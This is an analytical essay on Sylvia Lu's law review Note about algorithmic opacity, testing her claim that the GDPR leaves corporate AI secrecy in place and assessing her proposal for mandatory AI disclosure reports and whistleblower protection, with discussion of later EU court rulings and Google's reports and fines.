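# Sylvia Lu's "Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity"

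## What the Note argues and what it means by algorithmic opacity

*Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* (2022), by Sylvia Lu, is about the secrecy around companies' artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the problems it causes for data protection law, above all in the European Union. The *California Law Review* published it in volume 110 (pages 2087 to 2147) as a Note, a label that American law reviews generally reserve for student work. Lu was then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley. The piece had already won the Aldo J. Test Prize for the best Berkeley submission to the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s 2021 writing competition. Lu's curriculum vitae (2026) dates the Note to 2023, but the copyright line is dated 2022. Lu finished her doctorate in 2023, taught at the University of Michigan for two years, and became an assistant professor at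 American University's law school in Washington in August 2025.

In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Opacity, Private Accountability, and Corporate Social Disclosure*, Lu (2021) argued that US securities law, which already requires listed companies to inform investors about their business, should also require them to disclose information about their algorithms. The Note extends this idea to Europe, whose privacy law Lu regards as among the most robust and influential in the world. If companies can keep their algorithms secret despite that law, weaker laws have little chance of stopping them.

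The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies directly in every EU member state. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Companies must handle such data lawfully, fairly and transparently, collect it only for defined purposes, collect no more than those purposes require, keep it accurate, delete it when they no longer need it, and keep it secure. They must also be able to show that they do all this. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

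Lu does not number her premises, but the argument comes apart into five steps:

1. Companies' AI systems affect people's privacy and other rights.
2. Algorithmic opacity stops outsiders from detecting abuses of those rights.
3. The GDPR, strict as it is, leaves that opacity in place.
4. Regular company reports on AI, together with legal protection for employees who expose wrongdoing, would reduce it.
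5. Lawmakers should therefore require both.

Steps 3 and 4 take up more than half of the Note. Step 2 gets about ten pages, although the later steps depend on it, because reports that reveal abuses add little if outsiders can already see the abuses. Lu calls these outsiders stakeholders, and they include users, shareholders, regulators, researchers, advocacy groups and communities.

### Technical opacity, legal opacity and managerial invisibility

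Lu uses "algorithmic opacity" to mean whatever keeps stakeholders from examining an AI system's inner workings and outputs. She distinguishes three forms.

Technical opacity arises when a system's computations become too complex to understand. The main case is deep learning, in which a neural network adjusts many layers of connections together as it learns from data, so a person looking at the finished network cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Lu also includes the difficulty that consumers, shareholders and regulators without technical training have in following any algorithm.

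Legal opacity comes from trade secrets law. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or readily accessible, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Copyright and patents protect algorithms poorly in Europe, so companies rely mainly on trade secrecy; Lu's example is Google's search engine. She adds that a company can claim trade secrecy over almost anything connected with its AI, including information that doesn't meet the legal conditions, and that an outsider who has never seen the information would struggle to dispute the claim. Later scholarship supports her suspicion of such claims. Buccafusco and colleagues (2025, *Notre Dame Law Review*) describe companies using trade secrecy to keep harmful and discriminatory behavior from scrutiny, and Cofone and Strandburg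 (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that appeals to trade secrecy can mask self-serving behavior by decision-makers.

Managerial invisibility, which Lu also calls organizational secrecy, is a lack of access to information about a company's data management measures and about the organization it has built to comply with regulation. Lu again uses Google as an example, and expects it to report the negative effects of its algorithms, its breaches of privacy law or the resources it devotes to managing risks only if a law requires it to, because reporting takes time and money and may worry customers.

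Lu wrote without inside information, but some has since come out in the US government's monopoly case against Google, and it helps show how far each form of opacity applies to Google Search. Hyung-Jin Kim, an engineer who had started the company's page quality team 17 years earlier, explained the ranking system in a call with Google's lawyers. The notes became a court exhibit, the Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). The system scores pages on many "signals", such as the links that point to a page, the words on it, and how long users stay there before they return to the results. According to Kim, engineers craft almost all of these signals by hand. They look at the data, fit a curve and choose the thresholds, so that they know what to fix when something breaks. The exceptions Kim named are RankBrain and DeepRank, which rely on language models.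 A second exhibit from the Department of Justice describes Google breaking DeepRank's output down into signals that resemble the traditional ones.

Google had an interest in this account, since the government wanted it to share data with rivals and it argued that they would copy years of human work. Even so, the account suggests that the ranking system Lu picked is opaque mainly because Google keeps it secret, as its engineers can read most of it. Lu defines AI as algorithms with features of human intelligence, such as prediction and decision-making, which is broad enough to include a largely hand-built search engine. *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports that Google is still resisting disclosure, and that its head of search, Elizabeth Reid, has filed an affidavit against court-ordered disclosure of search data. Opacity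 that comes from secrecy is a point in favor of Lu's remedy, because a law can order a company to reveal what its engineers understand but can't make them explain something they don't understand.

Lu's division builds on an earlier one. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguished deliberate secrecy by companies and states, most people's technical illiteracy, and the mismatch between how machine learning works at scale and how humans reason. Lu combines the last two into technical opacity and splits deliberate secrecy into legal opacity and managerial invisibility. Combining them obscures a difference, since a plain-language report can help a reader who knows no code but will not help much with a network that its own builders cannot explain. Splitting secrecy is an improvement, though, because a company can keep quiet about its privacy staffing or complaint record without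 asserting any legal right to do so if nobody has required it to disclose them.

Lu added managerial invisibility late. In her 2021 article and in *Why the GDPR May Fail to Protect Individuals from Privacy Risks*, her March 2022 summary of the Note for a Duke University blog, she describes only algorithms that are incomprehensible and protected as trade secrets. In a footnote to the published version, she thanks Andrew Selbst, a law professor who commented on the draft at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in June 2022, for the idea of adding organizational opacity. She had already settled on her remedy by then, and the form of opacity she added is the one that company reports can address most directly. This does not make the addition wrong, but the remedy fits the problem well partly because Lu revised her account of the problem.

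### What the human rights framing does

In the EU, privacy and data protection are fundamental rights. Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private and family life, and Article 8 protects personal data. The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with a wider membership, also protects private life in its Article 8. The United States has no equivalent general right to data protection. Its federal privacy law is split into separate statutes for fields such as health records and credit reports, and Lu describes it as treating information privacy as a consumer right.

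Lu invokes the human rights of her title to argue that an existing EU reporting law can cover AI. The Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014 (NFRD) required large companies to report each year on environmental, social and employee matters, "respect for human rights", and corruption and bribery. It did not list data or algorithms, but Lu reasons that if data protection is a human right, it can come under "respect for human rights". The American version of her proposal could not rely on a similar provision, so she had to work through the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which serve investors first.

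Lu's link between privacy as a human right and corporate disclosure holds, but it establishes less than the title may suggest. Lu writes that privacy issues "can fall within" the NFRD, meaning that its wording permits their inclusion. This gives lawmakers a place to add a duty to report on AI, but it does not establish that companies already had one. The Charter does not settle what a company must reveal either, because it addresses EU institutions and member states, while the detailed duties of private companies come from legislation such as the GDPR.

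### Four areas of harm

Lu sorts the damage into four areas and attributes much of it in each area to opacity. Some of the examples support this much better than others.

*Data collection.* Tracking algorithms gather data from phones, wearable devices and household gadgets, and companies combine it into profiles of individuals. Lu imagines a company that announces its smart-home devices use privacy-preserving techniques, but outsiders cannot measure how well these work. When tracking is covert, opacity helps cause the harm as well as hiding it, because people cannot refuse or meaningfully agree to data collection they do not know about. Premise 2 is most convincing here, but the evidence is thin because Lu names no company. The nearest case, which appears later in the Note, is a $5 billion lawsuit filed in 2020 that accused Google of tracking people who browsed in "private" mode. In that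 case, outsiders found enough to sue on even though Google had no duty to report on its AI.

Lu defines manipulation as using AI to find a person's vulnerabilities in their data and steer their decisions with tailored content. Her most detailed example is Google's plan to target ads without tracking individuals. The plan, Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), would have sorted people by their browsing history into more than thirty thousand interest groups, by Lu's count. Critics objected that advertisers could still extract sensitive information and combine a person's group with details of their browser. Google then proposed a replacement, Topics, which had about 350 groups, none based on sensitive categories such as race or gender. Lu notes that Google acknowledged advertisers could combine Topics with other data to infer sensitive facts.

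All of this was public. Google had announced both designs, journalists had written about them, and Google itself made the admission about Topics. Individual users may well not have known which group they were in, and Lu is right that they had no practical way to contest it. But the episode is a better argument for disclosure than for premise 2, because Google published a design, people found fault with it, and Google changed it, though not enough to satisfy Lu.

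The Cambridge Analytica affair, which Lu cites under the same heading, fits her premise much better. The British consultancy processed the data of up to 87 million people without authorization and used Facebook data to target political advertising before the 2016 US presidential election. The harm came from a failure to control access to the data, and opacity kept the public from learning its extent until a whistleblower and the press revealed it in 2018. Lu also states as fact that the advertisements manipulated swing voters into supporting Donald Trump, but evidence that the company targeted voters does not establish that it changed their votes.

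Lu's medical example concerns heart disease. Doctors long regarded it as a man's illness, so most of the records come from men, and much health data comes from military sources, in which women make up only 6%. An AI program trained on such records may recognize a heart attack in a man but attribute the same symptoms in a woman to mental illness. Secrecy did not cause this bias, which existed in medicine before it appeared in any algorithm. Researchers had described it openly, and Lu takes the example from a 2020 article in *Forbes*. Opacity matters here to a narrower question than the one Lu poses, because an outsider may still be unable to learn whether a particular hospital's product was trained on data mostly from men and whether anyone corrected for it.

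Facebook is the clearest example of concealment. According to the company's own research, 64% of all joins to extremist groups on the platform happened because Facebook had recommended the group. The recommendation system caused the harm and would have done so even without secrecy, but the public didn't learn the figure until it leaked. If Facebook had been required to publish such findings, regulators would have seen the figure earlier. Because companies are especially reluctant to publish figures like this, Lu wants whistleblower protection as well as required reports.

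*Data management.* This covers how companies organize themselves to protect data: their risk controls, their policies, the people in charge. Managerial invisibility is at its most plausible here, since outsiders seldom see any of it. Lu cites a survey in which only 20% of companies in the United States and the EU counted as compliant with the GDPR. It dates from July 2018, less than two months after the law took effect, and so it is weak evidence about the state of things in 2022. She also reports that by 15 May 2022 authorities had imposed at least 1,079 fines under the GDPR, worth €1.62 billion, and had fined Google at least €205 million. (The fines on Google that her footnote lists add up to €233.6 million. The discrepancy lies in a Hungarian fine, which the footnote puts at €28 million; the total in the text works only if it was some €28,000.)

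These fines are hard to reconcile with premise 2, because in each case a regulator did detect something under the existing law, despite the existing opacity. Lu answers that authorities have investigated only a small part of the misconduct. She may be right, and the Facebook figure shows that companies can have damaging knowledge that nobody outside has. But known cases cannot establish how much misconduct remains hidden. Her examples support a more modest premise, that opacity delays detection, sometimes by years, and makes it depend on leaks, lawsuits and reporters. Where a practice was already public, as with Topics, the obstacle must be what the law permits or how authorities enforce it.

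## Why Lu finds the GDPR insufficient

Premise 3 is that the GDPR, though strict, leaves algorithmic opacity in place. *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* tests this on four of the regulation's protections: consent, limits on automated decisions, transparency duties, and data protection by design. For each, Lu sets out the law, looks for a gap and illustrates it with Google's privacy documents. A gap supports the premise only if it lies in the law itself. If Google breaks a rule that already requires openness, or a regulator takes years to enforce it, better enforcement may be a more natural remedy than a new reporting duty. The Note often doesn't distinguish between gaps in the law, violations of it and slow enforcement.

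### Consent and control

Article 6 requires companies to have a legal ground for processing personal data, such as consent, the performance of a contract or a legitimate interest. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of agreement, made by a clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent.

Lu doubts that people can give informed consent to AI. Google's Privacy Checkup, for example, takes users through settings for ads, web activity, location, YouTube history and third-party access, each with a lengthy description. In a 2019 European Commission survey, about 60% of Europeans said they read privacy statements, but only 13% read them in full. Lu thinks even that 13% learn little, because companies don't have to describe how their algorithms use the data or what could go wrong, and outsiders cannot check whether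 a notice is true. Google's privacy policy gives "better services" as the purpose of its data use, which can cover almost anything.

These complaints are fair, but European law had already dealt with very similar ones. In January 2019 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million under the GDPR. *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, lists the grounds as lack of transparency, inadequate information and lack of valid consent for personalized ads. According to Hughes Hubbard's *CNIL fines Google 50 million for GDPR violations*, the CNIL found that Google breached Article 12 because its terms and privacy options were hard to reach, and Article 13 because its information was unclear and incomplete.

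Lu lists this fine in a footnote but leaves it out of her discussion of consent, where it matters most because it shows that the law limited how vague Google could be. However, the policy Lu analyzes dates from nine months after the fine, and she still finds it vague, so the fine may have addressed the problem without solving it.

### Automated decisions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorized by a law that provides safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

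Lu finds Article 22 of the GDPR too narrow in several ways. A system that only sorts or recommends may not count as making a "decision," and "significant effects" has no clear definition. The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can avoid it by saying that its staff took part. The consent exception also lets a company rely on the consent of people who badly need a loan or are too tired to read another notice.

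A credit score shows how these limits combine. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because a credit agency's software gave them a low score. The refusal is clearly significant. But the agency can say that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision, while the bank can say that an employee made it, so it was not solely automated. If the applicant asks for an explanation, the bank does not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency denies having decided anything.

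This is roughly what happened to a customer of SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The customer failed to get credit because of a SCHUFA score and asked for information about the logic behind it, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. A court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), more than a year after the Note. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

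The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, and not just the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22. The agency must fit within one of the three exceptions. The judgment also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, which settled a question Lu had left open. The ruling closes much of the gap around the word "decision", but whether a lender relied heavily on the score is still a question of fact. The lender may claim that the score was one consideration among many, and the applicant has little means of checking.

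Personalized search results, Lu's own example, are different. She expects Google to argue that humans play some part in them and that they have no legal effects. The first argument is weak, because engineers who tune a ranking system do not review the results that each user sees. The second is much stronger, because a different order of links seldom affects someone as seriously as a refused loan. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, considered the effects of targeted advertising typically too minor to count as well. SCHUFA did not change this, so Lu has identified a real limit in the law.

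Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé read Article 22 more broadly than Lu does. In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), they argue that "significant effects" can include marketing manipulation and price discrimination, and that a decision can still count as solely automated when a human takes part only nominally. If they are right, Article 22 already covers much of what Lu places outside it, and the problem is that regulators and courts interpret it too narrowly. Lu quotes both claims in footnotes but does not answer them in the text, although Malgieri commented on her draft. SCHUFA lends some support to their view of human involvement, since a credit score stays within Article 22 if a lender's staff mostly follow it. Their claim about marketing is plausible, but the Court has not yet adopted it.

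Lu's best point about Article 22 is that a company judges for itself whether its staff's involvement in a decision is meaningful and whether the effects are significant, and it does not have to publish its reasoning. Token involvement does not count under the Working Party's guidelines, but somebody has to detect it, and from outside, an employee who approves every score without looking may seem just like one who weighs each case.

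Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly avoids this difficulty by entitling people to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. When Lu wrote, the Act was still a draft and did not include this right. The right applies only to decisions that rest on the output of a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right still applies if a human signs off on it. The list includes credit scoring and recruitment but not ordinary web search or advertising. This right and most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

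On the same day, the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR itself as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may make solely automated decisions. A company could also treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would widen the exception Lu already considers too generous. Another amendment would let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. None of these changes can take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text.

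### Transparency

Articles 12 to 15 contain the GDPR's main duties to inform. Companies must explain their processing in clear language, notify people when they collect data, and give them access to their data on request. For decisions under Article 22, they must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

Lu objects that this extra duty does not bind companies whose systems fall outside Article 22, and that the GDPR does not cover systems running on anonymized data at all. Companies also give this notice in advance, she argues, so it tells people which categories of data a company uses and how it builds a profile, but not whether the system later turned out to be biased or processed data without authorization. And when a system is too complex to explain, a company can give a technical description and omit anything controversial. Google's policy,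 for example, has three short passages on automation, none of which mentions a risk. They describe how Google keeps some data on users' devices through federated learning, customizes search results and ads, and recognizes patterns in data, as in Google Translate.

A Hungarian case shows that the law can make a company disclose more than this. A person searched for their own name on Google, saw ads for other providers in their line of work, and suspected that Google had linked their name to their profession. They asked whether AdWords, Google's advertising system, used their name as a keyword, how often it had shown ads in response, and by what algorithm. After many emails, Google replied that it could not tell which of its departments would know. The person complained to the Hungarian data protection authority. According to the authority's decision, NAIH (2020), Google then identified the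 data it had used and explained when, how often and by what method it had displayed results. The authority found that Google had breached Articles 12 and 15 by answering late. The right of access therefore gave the person an explanation of how an algorithm had actually been used, which a notice in advance could not have done. But the person had to complain to a regulator to get it, and nobody else received the answer.

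In February 2025, the CJEU strengthened this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome.

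The judgment also requires a company that claims trade secrecy to submit the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's right and decides how much to reveal. National law cannot set a blanket rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The judgment considerably narrows two of the gaps Lu identifies. Companies must do more than give notice in advance, and they can no longer refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. The judgment also weakens her complaint that companies need not disclose mathematical formulas, since most people would learn nothing from a formula. However, it does not cover systems outside Article 22 or require companies to publish anything. People must suspect a problem before they can ask about it, and bias may show up only when someone compares many people's results.

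### Data protection by design

Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into their systems from the start and, by default, to process only the data that each purpose requires. Lu considers this too vague to enforce. A company could adopt a weak privacy technique, claim to have complied and never explain what it did. The only specific measure for AI she finds in Google's documents is federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices so that their raw data can stay there. At a company conference in May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that every Google product was "private by design" but did not mention the lawsuits over privacy.

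Lu makes Article 25 look emptier than it is. The only EU guidance she quotes on it is a Working Party opinion from 2014 about internet-connected devices, written before the GDPR existed. In October 2020 the EDPB adopted guidelines on Article 25 itself, which give examples of how to design for each data protection principle. Companies still have a good deal of freedom, but the guidance is now more specific than general encouragement.

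Her stronger objection is that Article 25 does not require a company to tell the public how it has complied. This is correct, and it is true of much of the GDPR. For example, companies must assess the impact of high-risk processing but need not publish the assessment. Lu also counts regulators among the stakeholders whom opacity keeps uninformed, but Article 58 lets them order a company to hand over information and give them access to its premises and equipment. They may lack the staff, or a reason, to use these powers. Premise 3 therefore holds much better for users, shareholders and researchers than for the authorities that enforce the law.

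### What the study of Google can establish

Lu's evidence for all four gaps comes mostly from the public documents of one company, Google, and these can show only what Google chose to tell its users. An omission from a policy does not prove a breach, because Google may have taken a measure without describing it, or the law may not have required a description. Lu also cannot easily argue that the omissions at least show what the GDPR permits, because that assumes the policy was lawful, and the CNIL had already penalized Google over its privacy information.

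The documents are also old. Lu cites the policy of 15 October 2019, yet she criticizes Google's "current" policies for failing to mention what advertisers could infer through Topics, which Google proposed in January 2022. Google is also an awkward test of Article 22, because Lu herself says its search results may fall outside the article. Lenders and employers make the kind of decision Article 22 is about, and both CJEU cases concerned credit scoring. A wider sample would also have included successful enforcement against AI. CMS reports that in February 2022 the Hungarian authority fined Budapest Bank about €653,000 for unlawfully using AI to analyze customers' calls, including the customers' emotional state.

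Lu's figures for Google's fines also need correcting. The Hungarian fine that did not fit her total never existed, and the other entries add up to €205.6 million. Enforcement Tracker, the database she cites, lists the fine as €28 in its entry *Google Ireland Ltd*, but even that is wrong. In the AdWords case described above, NAIH did not fine Google. NAIH paid the complainant 10,000 forints, about €28, because it had missed its own deadline.

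The Belgian fine of €600,000 was also no longer in force by the time Lu wrote. The Belgian authority had named the American company, Google LLC, as responsible for the processing but fined its subsidiary, Google Belgium. In June 2021 a Brussels appeal court, the Cour des marchés (2021), held that the authority could not fine Google Belgium without showing how the subsidiary's activities were tied to that processing. ComplyCloud, a compliance firm, confirms that the court annulled both the decision and the fine.

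Nearly three quarters of Lu's total comes from two French fines of December 2021 that were not issued under the GDPR. In the CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021), the regulator applied Article 82 of the French Data Protection Act, which implements the EU's older ePrivacy Directive and governs how websites place cookies on people's devices. (Lu also swaps the amounts. Hunton's *CNIL fines big tech companies 210 million euros for cookie violations* gives €90 million for Google LLC and €60 million for Google Ireland.) Lu calls the fines penalties for "data protection violations", which is broad enough to include cookies, but then the total should also include the €100 million in cookie fines from December 2020, which France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'Etat, upheld. Her corrected total is €55 million under the GDPR, or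 €305 million with the cookie fines.

The legal basis affects which authority handles a case. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads cross-border cases, and for Google, that is the Irish authority. Google argued that the Irish authority should handle the cookie case too. The CNIL refused because the GDPR's procedure does not apply to cookie placement, and it issued the fines about nine months after the first complaints.

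A GDPR case against Google's YouTube went very differently. The privacy group noyb complained in Austria in January 2019 that YouTube had given a user only a fraction of their data, and the Austrian authority took five and a half years to order full access. According to noyb, which is not a neutral source, Google's argument that the Irish authority was responsible for the case caused much of the delay. The breach was obvious enough for an outsider to complain about at the start, so more disclosure about algorithms would not have shortened the delay, which was procedural.

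### The United States

Lu says very little about US privacy law in the Note. She contrasts its separate statutes and opt-out approach with the GDPR, mentions an American lawsuit over Google's private browsing mode, and addresses her recommendations to lawmakers in "the United States and elsewhere". The California Consumer Privacy Act appears in a footnote. She does not test any American privacy statute the way she tests the GDPR, so her conclusion that weaker laws must do worse is an inference.

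California has since adopted rules on automated decisions under that act. They took effect in January 2026, and companies already using such systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. Companies must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the system reached its result, and in many cases let them opt out. Human review exempts a decision only if the reviewer understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. This test is more exact than the GDPR's "solely". But the rules exclude advertising and let companies withhold trade secrets from their explanations, so California also has two of the gaps Lu found in Europe.

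## The remedy: company reports on AI and protected whistleblowers

In *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity*, Lu proposes annual public reports on companies' use of AI, which she calls algorithmic disclosures, and legal protection for employees who reveal what those reports leave out. These would add to two methods scholars had already proposed for holding companies to account for their algorithms. In an impact assessment, a company examines the harm a system may do before using it. In an audit, the company's own staff or an outside firm checks how the system performs. Lu considers both useful, but objects that outsiders rarely see the results, so shareholders, communities and human rights groups cannot judge whether an assessment was truthful or thorough.

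Her objection was stronger in 2022 than it is now. The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted that October, covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services pose, including to privacy, undergo an independent audit, and publish reports on both. Google, for example, has published its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) and a report on how it is responding to its audit (Google, 2025). But the Act does not cover banks, employers or hospitals, and Lu's description still largely holds for them.

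### Four principles

Lu starts from materiality, the test for what belongs in a company report. Under US securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The NFRD also covers how the company's activities affect other people, so information can be material for financial or social reasons. Companies normally apply the test themselves. Lu would treat the use of AI as material "by default", so a company could not avoid reporting it by judging it immaterial. But the test then no longer helps a company decide what to leave out, and that decision has to rest on her other principles.

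The principle of comprehensible disclosure requires companies to explain the design and performance of their AI systems to readers without technical training. The principle of minimum necessary disclosure limits the disclosure to critical aspects of how they use AI that raise public concerns. Lu sets this limit because complete openness would expose trade secrets and personal data, and because readers who receive too much information miss what matters, as they do with long privacy policies.

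The last principle divides disclosure into two layers. Large companies that develop AI-based products or services would regularly publish partial information. They would make full disclosure, which could include source code and databases, only to a public authority and only when an investigation required it, for instance to reproduce a decision and find out why a system went wrong. The CJEU later took a similar approach to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

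Much of this design comes from Lu's 2021 article on US securities law, which proposed four principles: stakeholder interests, sustainability, comprehensible disclosure and minimum necessary disclosure. The Note keeps the last two by name, and the first two reappear in the social side of materiality. Lu also credits the article for the idea of two layers. The article placed AI under headings that listed companies already use in their US filings, such as risk factors and legal proceedings. The Note uses the NFRD's topics instead. The main addition is whistleblower protection, which the 2021 article's abstract does not mention.

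### Five topics, and what Google reported

The NFRD requires companies to report on five topics. Lu goes through each, using Google's *2021 European Union NFRD Report* (2021) to show how little companies revealed about AI.

| Topic | Examples of what Lu would require | What she found in Google's 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Business model | Which products use AI, how the company handles their data, how much revenue they bring in | No account of the role of AI in the business |
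| Policies and due diligence | The board's role, staff and money for data protection, how employees supervise automated decisions | Changes to the privacy policy in 2018, a commitment to the GDPR, the AI Principles of 2018 |
| Outcomes | How well privacy policies have worked, lawsuits and investigations over privacy or AI | Nothing on the results of its privacy policies |
| Principal risks | Practices that may lead to privacy violations, whom they would affect, how the company prevents them | No privacy risk among the principal risks |
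| Performance indicators | Eleven figures that readers can compare across companies | No figures on AI |

The item on supervising automated decisions is among the best, because Article 22 of the GDPR leaves companies to judge privately how involved their staff are. If a company had to publish how employees review these decisions, a regulator would have a specific claim to check.

Her rules would also have made Google discuss its fines and the lawsuit over private browsing, but anyone could already read about those. The more valuable items are facts that only the company knows, which three of the eleven indicators cover: the number of internal reports of possible privacy violations, the time the company takes to respond to incidents, and the share of data protection impact assessments it has completed. Even these need careful interpretation, since internal reports may increase because there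 are more violations or because employees have come to trust the reporting system. Readers would learn very little from some of the other indicators. The "proportion of AI-based business models" has no obvious unit, and the proportion of staff involved in automated decisions does not show whether those staff ever change a decision.

Google's reports from the years before and after support Lu's description. Google's *European Union NFRD Report 2020* (2020) describes the company's 2018 privacy changes and its AI Principles in the chapter on human rights. Google's *European Union NFRD Report 2022* (2022) repeats most of this text and adds product features such as the automatic deletion of search and location history. Both reports also describe how a group that included executives, ethicists and human rights specialists formally reviewed new projects against the AI Principles. This is the sort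 of governance measure Lu wants to see, but Google did not report how many projects the group had examined or turned down.

By 2022 the privacy and AI passages had their own chapter, called "Data ethics", probably because a Danish law requires large companies to report on their data ethics policy or explain why they have none. Google's Danish subsidiary needed the 2022 report, and Google listed that law among the report's legal grounds. This is a small test of Lu's idea, and the new chapter was mostly old text under a new heading. That suggests Lu is right to want specific items and figures, because a company can meet a broad reporting duty with general statements.

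But Google had published more elsewhere than its NFRD reports suggest. Alphabet, its parent company, had warned investors in its annual reports since early 2019 that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) discussed the company's 2018 decision not to release general-purpose facial recognition tools. Lu's reading still has independent support. Ranking Digital Rights' *Google, LLC* (2022), a scorecard of the policies in force on 1 November 2021, found no evidence of robust human rights due diligence on the company's algorithms. Google had published its principles and some of its decisions, but little that would let an outsider check whether it followed the principles.

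A reporting duty on "large firms" would also have to specify which company in a multinational group must report, and on whose operations, a question Lu does not pursue. The NFRD applied to "public-interest entities", such as listed companies and banks, with more than 500 employees. Sweden extended the requirement to all companies with more than 250. According to Google, its Swedish subsidiary was the only part of the company that had to report in 2020. Lu's main example of European reporting therefore existed only because Swedish law was stricter than the directive.

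### Is this the minimum necessary?

Besides the eleven indicators, Lu's long list includes seven questions about risk, such as how the company defines AI-related risks to privacy and human rights and how often it reviews them. For automated decisions, a company would have to explain where the data comes from, which categories of data it uses and why, how it selects the data and trains on it, which variables matter, the reasoning behind the decisions, and what harm it expects. This would apply even to decisions without legal effects if they raised privacy or "democratic concerns". A company the size of Google has many systems that might qualify, and an honest report on all of them could run to hundreds of pages.

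Lu could reply that "minimum" limits how detailed each answer must be, since none of the items in the public report requires source code. That would protect trade secrets but not prevent overload, her other reason for the principle. She also does not rank the items, so a company could bury an important one among many trivial ones, which is her complaint about privacy policies. Her principle would be better served by a short annual report of key figures for shareholders and journalists, and a separate public register of individual systems that researchers could search.

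### Whistleblowers

Lu expects critics to object that companies will publish only good news. Her answer is that employees can check the reports from inside. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, self-employed workers and shareholders who learn of a breach of EU law through work and have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. It provides three channels:

- People can report internally, through a system that the company sets up. The Directive encourages them to start here where they can.
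- They can report to a competent authority, either afterwards or straight away.
- They can go public, for example through the press, if their earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. They may also do so if reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing.

Employers may not dismiss, demote, transfer or harass someone for making a protected report, and member states must penalize employers who do. If a whistleblower suffers such treatment, the employer has to prove it had another reason. The protection can also cover reports that reveal trade secrets.

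Lu's main example is Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who collected tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the press in 2021. According to Haugen, Facebook knew that its algorithms promoted extreme content and harmed users, but continued to put profit first. The case shows how much an insider can reveal, since Facebook was very unlikely to disclose such material in an annual report.

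Haugen's case is a less convincing example of what the Directive can do. She worked in the United States, where the Directive does not apply, and even in Europe her position would have been uncertain. The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including data protection, or practices that defeat the purpose of that law. An employee who reports a GDPR violation is therefore protected, but an algorithm can promote extreme content without breaking any of these laws. Haugen got around a similar difficulty in the United States by complaining to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Facebook had misled its investors. She could do this because Facebook already had a legal duty to tell them the truth.

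Lu presents whistleblowing mainly as a way to keep company reports honest, but her whistleblower proposal also depends on her reporting proposal. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, describes how the company manages AI risks, and was published under a voluntary international scheme. If a company made a misleading statement in a report like this, an employee who exposed it might have no breach of law to report, unless the statement broke a law against deceiving consumers or investors. Under a binding reporting duty, the statement itself would be a breach, provided that lawmakers brought the new duty within the Directive's scope.

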